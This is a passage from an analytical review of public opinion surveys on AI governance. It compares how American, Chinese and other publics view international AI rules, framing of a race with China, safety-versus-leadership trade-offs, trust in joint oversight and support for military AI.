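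Taken at face value, that result means that both American and Chinese respondents preferred a UN proposal to one from their own government, the opposite of what we would expect from national loyalty alone. People may see the UN as neutral, or they may reason that other countries are more likely to accept a proposal from the UN than one from a superpower. Distrust of both superpowers outside their borders is consistent with these explanations. The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* reports that about half of respondents across 25 countries had confidence in the EU's ability to manage AI responsibly, while smaller shares had confidence in the United States or China.

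The UN result doesn't show how much the rival's name repels people. Americans who rank the UN first might put the United States second and China a distant last, or they might be nearly indifferent between the two countries. The first pattern would be strong evidence that rivalry shapes opinion on AI treaties, and the second would be evidence against it. The result might also differ today. In summer 2024, "US leads" meant leadership by the Biden administration, and the phrase may attract or repel different people now that the Trump administration describes AI as a race to win.

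The researchers also compared nationalists with everyone else. They charted the share of people who supported at least four of the six proposals they saw, by age, sex, education, income, employment, ideology and nationalism, again without printed values. In their conclusions, they describe highly educated and young people as somewhat more supportive but do not mention nationalists. The gap between nationalists and others was probably modest, since the researchers would likely have reported a large one, but this is only an inference from their summary.

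When asked directly about their worries, people most often named autonomous weapons and job losses, yet agreements on user data attracted more support than agreements on weapons. Gallego and colleagues say the reason is unclear and wonder whether people think governance works better for privacy. Fear that rivals will cheat could also explain the result. A country that breaks an agreement on user data mainly harms individuals, while one that secretly builds banned weapons gains an advantage over countries that comply. That advantage could make people fear AI weapons most and also have less faith in a treaty against them. Researchers could test this by checking whether strong enforcement raises support more for weapons agreements than for data agreements.

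### Why Americans and Chinese might differ from the rest

Lundgren and Tallberg group the United States and China together as the two dominant AI powers, whose citizens are "less willing to embrace international governance". They note that this resembles findings from research on trade and the environment, where people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. This idea is related to relative gains, since a country that is ahead has more to lose from shared rules, but the experiment did not test it.

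Grouping Americans with the Chinese is also less natural than it looks, because Americans differ from the Chinese about as much as they differ from Germans. The American effect of +0.4 is 4.4 points above the Chinese effect and 3.8 points below the German one, and both gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The 3.0-point gap between Americans and Britons is borderline and could be due to chance. The Chinese public prefers national rules while the American public is neutral, and the two may have different reasons.

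If rivalry were the reason, the preference for national rules should be strongest in warfare, where falling behind would do the most harm. The Chinese results fit this explanation, since Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules on military AI, even though the pooled sample favored international rules more on that subject than on any other. The American results fit less well, because Americans had no significant preference on warfare either. Fear of China may lead some Americans to prefer national control of military AI while fear of an arms race leads others to prefer international rules, so that the two effects cancel out. But the rivalry explanation would then be compatible with both a strong preference and no preference, which makes it hard to test with these data.

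Population size does not explain much. India has more people than the United States, yet Indians preferred international rules by 5.4 points. A strong AI industry is not enough to lower demand for international rules either, because India, Germany and the United Kingdom all rank in the top ten of the AI index that Lundgren and Tallberg used. A country's power to set rules on its own may matter. American and Chinese regulators can impose terms on the leading companies at home, while a Brazilian regulator faces companies based elsewhere and gains influence over them through international rules. This difference would lower demand for international rules in the United States and China, the two countries where it is low, even if nobody there thought about a race. Because the sample includes only two such countries and they are also rivals, the effects of power and rivalry can't be separated in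 these data.

The explanation based on trust in one's own government fits China best. Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government over technology firms, at 10.5 points, and people who want their government in charge would understandably prefer national rules. Americans preferred government by only 2.8 points. Trust is also hard to separate from rivalry. Li (2026) found in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* that both publics trust their own government most and the rival's least, so a Chinese respondent may reject rules "agreed internationally by many countries" because they trust the Chinese government or because they distrust the American one.

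Chinese respondents might instead have given the answers they thought were safe. This seems less likely to explain their preference for national rules, because the Chinese government has proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, so respondents could have supported international rules without contradicting official policy.

The countries also differ in how many internationalists they have. Agreement with the question on global problems and sovereignty was relatively high in Brazil and India and more evenly spread in the United States. This mix may explain part of the American result without any special view about AI, but it can't explain all of it. If internationalists everywhere favored international rules by 5 points and everyone else were indifferent, an average of +0.4 would mean that only 8% of Americans were internationalists, which is far too few for an evenly spread population. In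 China, where the average was −4.0, some respondents must prefer national rules, because a mix of people who favor international rules and people who are indifferent can't produce a negative average.

In December 2025, some American respondents may have read "national level" as a position in the dispute over state AI laws, which Trump had asked Congress a month earlier to replace with one federal standard. They could then have chosen or avoided it for reasons unrelated to other countries. The survey's introduction referred to rules set by each country, which should have prevented most of this confusion.

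People can want their country to stay ahead in AI without wanting national control of it. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavorably, but they preferred managing AI systems through multinational and public-private partnerships. Zhang and Dafoe found the same combination in 2018, when many people wanted both military investment and cooperation with China.

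### Adding a race frame

Both experiments also left out what a country could lose by joining an agreement, which is the focus of messages about winning the AI race. In related work in the same six countries, Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, gave people arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government rules. On most subjects, the arguments about costs lowered support for regulation more than the other arguments changed it. The claim that rules will hand the lead to China is also an argument about the costs of regulation, so respondents who heard it first might choose differently from those who saw a proposal that mentioned no such loss.

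A choice experiment would be a good way to test this. Researchers could give a random half of respondents a short text about the race before the first pair, and compare the effect of the international level in the two halves. With a sample like Lundgren and Tallberg's American one, in which about 2,000 people judged nine pairs each, the standard error of that comparison would be about 1.3 points. The experiment could reliably detect a shift of 3.8 points, the size of the present gap between Americans and Germans.

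Explaining any effect of the race text would require proposals that also vary in whether the rival takes part and whether inspectors can verify its compliance. If the race text lowered support only for agreements without inspection, fear of cheating would be the likely reason. Concern about relative gains or national control would be more plausible if support fell even for agreements that bound the rival and allowed inspections.

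## American polls that set a lead over rivals against safety

Both choice experiments left out what a country might lose by joining an agreement. The main objection in public debate is that China will take the lead if the United States slows down. Several American polls name the rival or state this risk, and some took place within days of the September 2026 dispute, more recently than the experiments. But each pollster wrote a different question and gave everyone in the sample the same wording, so the polls have no control group.

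### How much Americans care about being ahead

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a survey of 2,000 people and describes the public's answer to whether AI is a contest the country must win as "a resounding yes". This suggests far stronger support than Pew's 43%, though Pew's figure rises to 77% when the "somewhat important" answers are included.

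Counting people who lean toward each party, 54% of Republicans called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers, compared with 26% of those under 30.

Few Americans think their country is ahead in AI. In the same survey, 36% said China was more advanced and only 12% said the United States was, while 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure. Even among Republicans, just 17% said the United States was ahead. When Trump said in September that the country was ahead and should stay there, most voters probably didn't believe it was ahead. A message about catching up might fit their beliefs better, and in the trade experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the prospect of being overtaken was what lowered support for an agreement.

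Pew found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%), yet they cared less about US leadership. At the party level, then, seeing China as ahead didn't go with caring more about leading, though the pattern among individuals could be different.

The leadership question itself mentions no rival and no trade-off. But in the questionnaire, which Pew Research Center (2026) published separately, it comes directly after the question about whether the United States or China is more advanced, so respondents had just been asked about China. Nobody knows whether the 43% would have been lower if Pew had asked about leadership first.

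Pollsters seldom let people reject the idea of a race. American Compass (2026), a group that campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, offered that option in a YouGov survey of 1,000 people in May 2026. Asked about winning the AI race with China, 32% called it very important, 18% somewhat important and 10% not important, while 25% said that AI is not a race and 15% weren't sure. Among Democrats, more said that AI is not a race (35%) than called winning very important (21%). The group reports in its summary that 54% of Americans consider winning important, but the figures in its chart add up to 50%.

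The 25% is an imprecise measure of how many people reject the race frame, because the full answer also included optimism about technology: "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". People who reject the race because they think nobody would win it had no answer that suited them.

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), a survey of 1,978 registered voters for a technology industry group, found that 69% would be concerned if adversaries like China were winning the AI race. Respondents could say so without accepting any tradeoff, so the result is weak evidence of what they would give up to prevent a Chinese lead.

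AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults taken from September 24 to 28, about two weeks after Amodei's warning. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. According to Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

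The poll found much more widespread concern about human control than about competing with China. However, respondents rated each goal separately and could have called all of them highly important, so the poll doesn't show which goal they would sacrifice. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans stressed human control and innovation, but they differed on competition with other countries.

### Questions that make people choose

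The widest contrast comes from two polls published in the same week of September 2026. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from September 15 and 16, asked whether they prioritized safety or innovation most in AI. Safety got 76%, innovation got 12%, and 11% were unsure. Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18%. The published results don't name the pollster, so readers can't tell whether a campaign group paid for the poll. The question also came right after two about Trump's performance, which may have pushed some of his critics away from "innovation".

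The other poll, by Politico, asked whether it was acceptable to "slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), even though 63% saw a real possibility of that outcome. Trump's voters were especially likely to value a lead over other countries. Goddard gives no percentages for the split, so it could be an even division or a modest majority on one side.

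Other polls suggest that mentioning China is not enough to turn most Americans away from safety. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten chose a careful approach to managing AI's risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In a Fox poll five months later, most voters also put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

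The AI Policy Institute, which argues for stricter AI safety rules, got a similar result from 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (full questions in *AI Toplines*, 2026). One question compared the view that the government should help American companies innovate quickly and stay ahead of foreign competitors with support for more active safety review of advanced models. Respondents preferred safety review by 69% to 19%. The description of safety review mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, so respondents read about the dangers of AI as well as about staying ahead.

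Support for restraint was much lower when the pollster said that restraint might give China the lead. In March, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Of these voters, 43% chose limited regulation as the bigger risk, 33% chose strict rules, and 23% weren't sure.

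The last column of this table leaves out the undecided, because some questions made it easier than others to avoid choosing.

| Poll | Alternative to safety or restraint | Chose restraint | Chose the alternative | Restraint, without the undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Innovation | 76% | 12% | 86% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | about 80% |
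| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Helping companies innovate quickly and stay ahead | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Avoiding strict rules that might let China lead | 43% | 33% | 57% |

Support for restraint was highest when the question mentioned no rival, slightly lower when it mentioned staying ahead, and lowest when it said that restraint could mean losing the lead. The Politico split fits this pattern. Support seems to depend more on whether the question mentions that risk than on whether it names the rival. In the Fox and AI Policy Institute questions, respondents could easily assume that a careful country would stay ahead anyway.

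Even so, voters don't always split when a question states a drawback. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean losing the American lead to China. Republicans were more divided than Democrats, but more of them chose the rules than opposed them. Stricter rules may have sounded like a smaller step than the slowdown in Politico's question.

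The Napolitan poll had the opposite party pattern, with 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats calling limited regulation the bigger risk. With perhaps 350 people in each group, a gap of that size could be due to chance. But the figures don't support the idea that mentioning a Chinese lead automatically turns Republicans against regulation.

### Wanting an advantage and wanting rules

Change Research also surveyed 2,299 voters in March 2025. A majority wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress, and a majority wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive. Swartz concludes that voters want both, but that most choose safety when they have to pick one.

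The AI Policy Institute's June poll shows why that conclusion needs care. The same respondents who preferred safety review to helping companies stay ahead also answered this question about their goals:

| Question | More popular answer | Less popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which approach would you prefer? | More active safety review of advanced models (69%) | No new review requirements, and help for American companies to develop AI quickly (19%) |
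| Which goal do you prioritize more? | Keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage (71%) | Giving developers freedom to innovate and bring benefits to the public (17%) |

Staying ahead was part of the argument for the losing answer in one question and part of the winning answer in the other, but the losing answer in both would have left the companies alone. So when a poll sets safety against a race with China, some people who choose safety may be objecting to leaving the companies alone, not to the goal of beating China. They might react quite differently to a treaty that restrained American companies and also gave up an American advantage.

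Rivalry can also be a reason to favor restrictions. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of Republicans supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, compared with 61% of Democrats. American Compass asked people who would ban at least some chip sales to China which argument for a ban was most convincing. The most common choice was that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. Fewer than one in five chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead.

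That argument treats the technology as the danger and China as the country most likely to misuse it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, suggests that many people think similarly: 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Warnings about uncontrollable AI give people a reason to restrain every country, including their own, while warnings about misuse could make them want to restrain China and keep the technology for their own country.

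### Why a gap between polls does not prove a framing effect

The 76% in *Trump and AI* and the split in the Politico poll are consistent with a large framing effect. Chance can't explain a gap of that size. Two polls with margins of error of 4.0 and 4.2 points need to differ by about

$$\sqrt{4.0^2+4.2^2}\approx 5.8$$

points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Even the difference between the 76% and the AI Policy Institute's 69% just passes that test. The trouble is everything else that differs between the polls.

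The two polls may have reached different people. *Trump and AI* surveyed likely voters on online panels, while AP-NORC interviewed adults from a randomly recruited panel, and weighting only partly corrects such differences. The questions also covered different policies. "Safety" might mean testing a model before release, which many people can support without wanting a slowdown. Someone could therefore choose safety over innovation in one poll and oppose a slowdown in the other without changing their mind.

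Stating a policy's drawback also gives respondents new information, and they can reasonably change their answers because of it. Even if a pollster assigned the two questions at random, the difference in answers would measure the combined effect of the drawback and the wording. That might be enough for a politician who wants to know which argument works, but it doesn't show whether the word "race" affects answers by itself.

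America's New Majority Project came closer to testing the effect of framing AI as a race by asking the same people twice. In a poll from before the recent dispute, 66% of respondents at first preferred policies limiting rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies allowing it. After they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still preferred limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. The project's claim that the threat of China softens support for restrictions rests partly on this comparison.

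Asking the same people twice removes differences between samples. The 14-point rise is close to the rises in support for AI weapons that Gallup and Brookings recorded when their questions mentioned other countries' programs. But as with the Brookings questions, being asked a second time may have led people to reconsider. A control group that answered twice without the warning would have shown how many people change their answers anyway. The group presents the result as evidence that the China argument works, though half of its respondents still wanted limits after hearing it.

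Larger shifts can occur with no mention of China. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research had proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safeguards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Changing the alternative lowered support for the ban by 42 points. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) sensibly interprets the 63% as more a rejection of having no rules than a call for prohibition.

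Many polls on the AI race offer only two choices, such as caution or speed. Adding a middle option could change the result more than mentioning a rival, so campaigners have many ways to get the number they want. TechNet reports that 75% of voters want a single national AI policy, which would suit companies that object to state laws. But when the AI Policy Institute offered three options, only 16% said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and half wanted states to regulate it until Congress passed a law. Each result is useful to the organization that published it, but the two are compatible, since people can want a national policy eventually and state rules until then.

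### Treaties and a pause that China joins

The AI Policy Institute's June poll also has the question closest to one about a treaty. Respondents read that some policymakers want the United States to develop shared safety standards with other countries, much as it has agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, and then read arguments from both sides. Supporters said that AI risks cross borders and that coordinating with allies would make the standards more effective. Opponents said that agreements could constrain American AI and give foreign governments influence over US companies, while adversaries like China carried on without restrictions.

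Support was 55%, with 26% opposed and 19% unsure. Democrats favored the standards by 55% to 28%, independents by 60% to 16%, and Republicans by 49% to 33%. The opponents' argument implied that China would stay outside the agreement, so the question was closer to a test of whether Americans would accept standards shared with friendly countries while their main rival ignored them. It did not test support for mutual restraint. The result suggests that many voters would accept limits China doesn't share.

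The same people supported a formal domestic safety review of advanced models by 65% to 19%, after reading objections about red tape and slower innovation. Support for shared standards may have been lower because the standards were international or because of the objection about China. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents had no preference on average between national and international rules when nobody mentioned China, which suggests that the objection lowered support more. This is only a guess, because the surveys differ in many other ways.

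The AI Policy Institute's report makes Republican support look more uniform than it is. According to one heading, every oversight measure tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but the international standards got 49%, the lowest figure in the report's list of fifteen measures.

How a pollster describes international rules affects support for them. Brookings cites a July 2023 poll in which American voters heard arguments for both international and national regulation of AI. They preferred international regulation by 41% to 24%, and 60% preferred it for military uses such as nuclear weapons. That is a much stronger preference than Lundgren and Tallberg found in 2025, when respondents heard no such arguments. The questions were too different for these results to show that Americans have turned against international rules since 2023.

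In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two thirds of American adults backed an immediate pause on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. This figure may overstate support for a pause, because support for a temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute's results fell steeply once people could choose safeguards instead. In the Future of Life Institute survey, international scientific organizations were also among the top choices to decide how AI develops, ahead of the companies building it. Respondents may have been expressing trust in scientists more than a wish for international control.

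Support for a pause with China also depends on whether people expect China to comply. In the older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an international agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Someone with that view might reject any treaty or insist on strict inspections, and the poll didn't distinguish between these two positions. But most Americans favored an enforced ban on autonomous weapons in the Program for Public Consultation's poll, so many people must both distrust the party and support an enforced agreement.

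Many people also want deals with countries they distrust. When American Compass asked what Trump should do at an upcoming summit in Beijing, 66% wanted a deal to increase economic cooperation and 12% wanted a harder line. Even among respondents who took the most hostile view of China on three questions, 55% preferred a deal. However, unlike an economic deal, which promises gains to both countries, an AI treaty would require both to hold back.

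The stag hunt helps explain the Politico result. The worst outcome in that game is holding back alone, and Politico asked about something close to it, slowing down and potentially falling behind. A respondent who believed AI might destroy humanity could reasonably answer no and still want both countries to slow down together. A poll about slowing down alone can therefore understate support for a treaty.

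A pollster could check this by asking three randomly assigned groups whether the United States should slow the development of its most powerful AI systems. The first group would read nothing about China, the second would read that China will not slow down, and the third would read that China will slow down equally and that inspectors can confirm it. If support were much higher in the third group, fear of cheating would explain much of the opposition. With 1,000 people in each group, the poll could reliably detect differences of about 6 percentage points.

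### Races between companies

A race between companies poses a similar problem, but American law can bind every company in the country. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring companies developing AI to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 9% were opposed. Such a requirement would work like a treaty among the companies. No American company would lose ground to another by complying, and the government could punish those that cheated.

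The question briefly mentioned slower development, a milder drawback than falling behind China, whereas the AI Policy Institute's question on international standards included a full paragraph of opponents' objections. That difference alone could account for much of the gap between 86% and 55%. Support was 71% when the institute asked about mandatory safety testing before release, a question that also included objections but applied only to companies.

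Quinnipiac also asked what AI companies in the United States should do about the pace of development. Among four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. If all American companies slowed down, they would be acting together, but the country would be slowing down alone if Chinese companies carried on. Many of the 77% who wanted to stop or slow down may well have been thinking only about the companies. If so, their answers are compatible with the split that Politico found when its question mentioned the prospect of falling behind.

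Distrust of the companies probably helps explain these large majorities. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Fox poll of December 2025, 61% chose some part of government to oversee AI, almost the same as the 62% who preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones in the AI Policy Institute's poll. The technology industry was the most popular single choice in the Fox poll, at 28%, but Fox divided government into state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%).

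None of these results measures the effect of describing the companies as racing each other. Quinnipiac's question about standards mentioned companies developing AI but not competition between them. Describing a company race could well have the opposite effect from describing a race with China. It might raise support for shared standards, because few voters would feel loyal to one company and many already distrust the people running them. A pollster could test this by telling a random half of the sample that the companies are competing to release powerful systems first, then asking everyone whether all the companies should have to slow down together.

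## National loyalty, fear of China and trust in joint oversight

Asking people whether the United States should stay ahead of China mixes two attitudes, wanting one's own country to lead and fearing what happens if China does. RAND, an American research institute, measured these separately in a survey of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025, and also asked whom they would trust to run the most capable AI systems. The answers help show whether the people who want to win or the people who fear China are the ones who distrust joint oversight.

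### Wanting to lead and fearing China

In RAND's survey, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 72% also rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. Much of the gap between the 72% for American leadership and the 43% in Pew Research Center's 2026 survey comes from the choice of cutoff, since 44% of RAND's respondents rated American leadership at 9 or 10.

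The correlation between the two ratings was 0.56. Its square is 0.31, so how much people want the United States to lead accounts for less than a third of the variation in how much they fear a Chinese lead.

People more familiar with applications such as ChatGPT cared more about American leadership, after the researchers accounted for sex, education and age, but were about as worried about China as everyone else. RAND infers that people want America to lead largely because of the technology's benefits, and that they worry about China because of the wider rivalry between the two countries.

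That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out race talk as a cause of the worry. Familiarity with AI products is a poor measure of exposure to speeches about beating China, because people who have never used ChatGPT can hear those speeches on television every week.

### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* analyzes the question about trust. Respondents had to choose who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, picking one option: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

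"None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among those who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms got moderate support.

These results are less favorable to a joint oversight body than they first appear. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, so only the people who chose a multinational partnership were clearly open to sharing control with other countries. Even they may not have wanted a partnership with China, because the question didn't say which countries would take part. If, hypothetically, 30% of respondents chose "none of the above", "more than half" of the rest could be just over 35% of the whole sample, split between the two partnerships.

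The researchers treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion, and the question had no "don't know" option. But 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems at 6 or higher, and a person can want strict monitoring while trusting nobody on the list to run the systems. The distinction matters for any new institution, because people without an opinion may be easy to persuade, while people who distrust every institution listed would want proof that the new one works.

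On the other hand, accepting the multinational manager described in the question takes more trust than most proposals would need. A joint body could inspect AI companies without operating their systems, so some people who rejected a multinational manager might accept multinational inspectors.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found a similar openness to international control. American voters were more likely to want treaties, intergovernmental organizations and nongovernmental organizations to manage the risks of advanced AI than to want national governments or technology companies to. AI experts had the same preference but were less wary of national governments than voters were. The survey's international option also combined treaties, which take power away from Washington, with groups that don't, such as charities that publish safety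 reports.

### Which attitudes go with which choice

To find out who chose what, the researchers behind *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* used a multinomial logit regression. This method compares each answer with a baseline, in this case "none of the above", and estimates how the odds change when one attitude rises by a point and the other measured traits stay the same. For the US government, the part of the equation that concerns China is

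$$\ln\frac{P(\text{US government})}{P(\text{none of the above})}=\dots+0.135\times\text{concern about China}$$

A coefficient of 0.135 means that each extra point of concern multiplies the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by $e^{0.135}\approx 1.14$. Suppose that among people who rate their concern at 5, 10 choose the US government for every 20 who choose "none of the above". Among otherwise similar people who rate it at 10, the model predicts that nearly 20 choose the US government for every 20 who choose "none of the above".

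The table converts the published coefficients in the same way. A number above 1 means people with a higher rating were more likely to choose that answer over "none of the above". Estimates marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Answer | Each point of importance of US leadership | Each point of concern about Chinese dominance | Each point of importance of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
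| US government | 1.26 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Private firms | 1.19 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Public-private partnership | 1.28 | 1.04 (n.s.) | 1.02 (n.s.) |
| Multinational partnership | 1.18 | 0.96 (n.s.) | 1.23 |
| Foreign government | 1.27 | 1.12 (n.s.) | 0.69 |
| No oversight necessary | 1.31 | 1.00 (n.s.) | 0.73 |

People who were more concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Concern about China had no clear relationship with choosing a multinational partnership (coefficient −0.046).

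People who valued American leadership were more likely to choose the US government to oversee AI, but they were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership, choose a foreign government, or say that no oversight was necessary. So these results don't show that wanting to lead makes people like joint oversight. A simpler explanation is that people who care about AI give high ratings and have a view on who should run it, while people who don't care give low ratings and choose "none of the above".

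Comparing the US government directly with a multinational partnership avoids this problem. Raising concern about China from 5 to 10 multiplies the odds of choosing the government over the partnership by

$$e^{5\times(0.135+0.046)}\approx 2.5$$

The same change in the importance of American leadership multiplies them by only about 1.4. The researchers don't test these differences, but judging by their significance levels, the 2.5 is probably not due to chance and the 1.4 could be. Fear of China therefore seems to divide supporters of national control from supporters of joint control more sharply than the wish to lead does. If so, a message about winning the AI race may reduce support for joint oversight more if it dwells on China than if it celebrates American technology.

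In the researchers' regression, respondents who were more worried about China leaned toward the US government and the companies, but they were not measurably less likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above". This doesn't fully support the researchers' suggestion that tension with China may have to ease before Americans will accept governance by institutions outside the United States.

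In the Pew survey, older Americans cared most about leading. But in this regression, people born before 1980 had about 1.7 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", compared with people born from 1995 on. The older group was no more likely to choose the US government, so a greater readiness to give an opinion can't explain the difference.

### Trust in the rival

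Li (2025), in *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals*, surveyed Americans and Chinese about whom they trusted to lead global AI governance. Both groups trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Americans thus trusted technology firms more than the Chinese government for this role, although American polls find widespread distrust of the people who run those firms.

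A body led by either rival would therefore face serious distrust in the other country from the start, though a body led by neither could still work. Li's finding that Americans trust their own government most is compatible with the popularity of partnerships in the RAND survey, because someone can trust the US government more than any other single actor and still not want it to be in sole charge.

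The distrust extends beyond the two rivals. People in 25 countries trusted the EU more than the US or China to regulate AI, and Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that they also trusted their own country more. Trust in the EU was especially high in Germany and the Netherlands, according to The Media Line.

The national divide in trust also appears among experts. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that those who had gone to college in the United States trusted the Chinese government, military and technology companies much less than those who had gone to college in China did.

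Li found that people who see AI as beneficial and who support international cooperation gave higher trust ratings to a broad range of actors, including the rival government. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits and collaboration might therefore narrow the gap, but the surveys didn't test any messages. Some people may be more trusting in general, and so readier both to trust foreign governments and to favor working with them. If so, a message about shared benefits wouldn't necessarily make a suspicious person more trusting.

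### Hawks and people who see risks

Hawkishness, a readiness to see military force as justified and necessary, differs from both loyalty and fear of China. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) measured it in January 2026 among 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

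On 7-point scales, each extra point of hawkishness was associated with 0.17 points more support for military AI, so the most hawkish respondents scored about one point higher on support than the least hawkish, other things being equal. Belief in the benefits of AI had a stronger association, at 0.45 points. Each extra point of perceived risk from AI was also associated with 0.10 points more support, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

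One explanation the researchers offer resembles the logic of an arms race. People who think AI is dangerous, and expect other countries to build it anyway, may decide that their own military needs it. If so, warnings about AI's dangers could backfire by making AI seem more powerful and so increasing support for AI weapons. They also suggest that people who see high risks may just consider AI important, and acknowledge that a single survey can't distinguish between the explanations.

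A tendency among some respondents to agree with any survey statement could also explain why belief in AI's benefits and belief in its risks both go with more support.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it, but this worry is also associated with accepting military AI. Jungherr and colleagues expected people with faith in international rules and cooperation to see less need for military AI, but found that these people were slightly more supportive of it.

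Distrust of China was not clearly related to support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. But in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI. Distrust of a rival may lead to support for arming mainly where the threat feels close. The analysis was unplanned, and 1,000 people per country are too few to rule out a weak relationship. The survey also did not measure support for treaties, and people who support military AI might well accept a treaty that bound a rival.

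### Chinese opinion on cooperation and a pause

The most direct evidence on Chinese views of AI cooperation comes from China Brief's *Survey*, which polled 1,028 students at two elite universities, Tsinghua and Peking, in April 2024. In the poll, 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 25.7% agreed.

A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain that majority, because its members disagreed with the statement. But the question measured a belief about safety, not support for an agreement. Some students may have disagreed because they doubted that AI would be developed safely even with cooperation.

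The students were less keen on pausing large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months, which 35% favored and 43% opposed. American polls that the researchers cite found 51% to 61% support for a similar pause in 2023. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organization, also found limited support in China, where 27.4% of respondents backed a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In answer to a separate question, 90.8% backed mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules.

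Optimism is the most likely reason for the opposition to a pause. Eighty percent of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17% saw it as a possible threat to the human race. Students who thought China was behind might also have opposed a pause out of rivalry, because a pause that binds everyone would keep China from catching up. The survey can't separate the two motives.

The wider Chinese public also worries more about the United States than about AI. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports an online survey of 2,000 people in mainland China, with quotas for gender, age, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated 17 threats to China from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high):

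| Threat | Average rating | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 44% |
| AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI | 2.86 | 30% |

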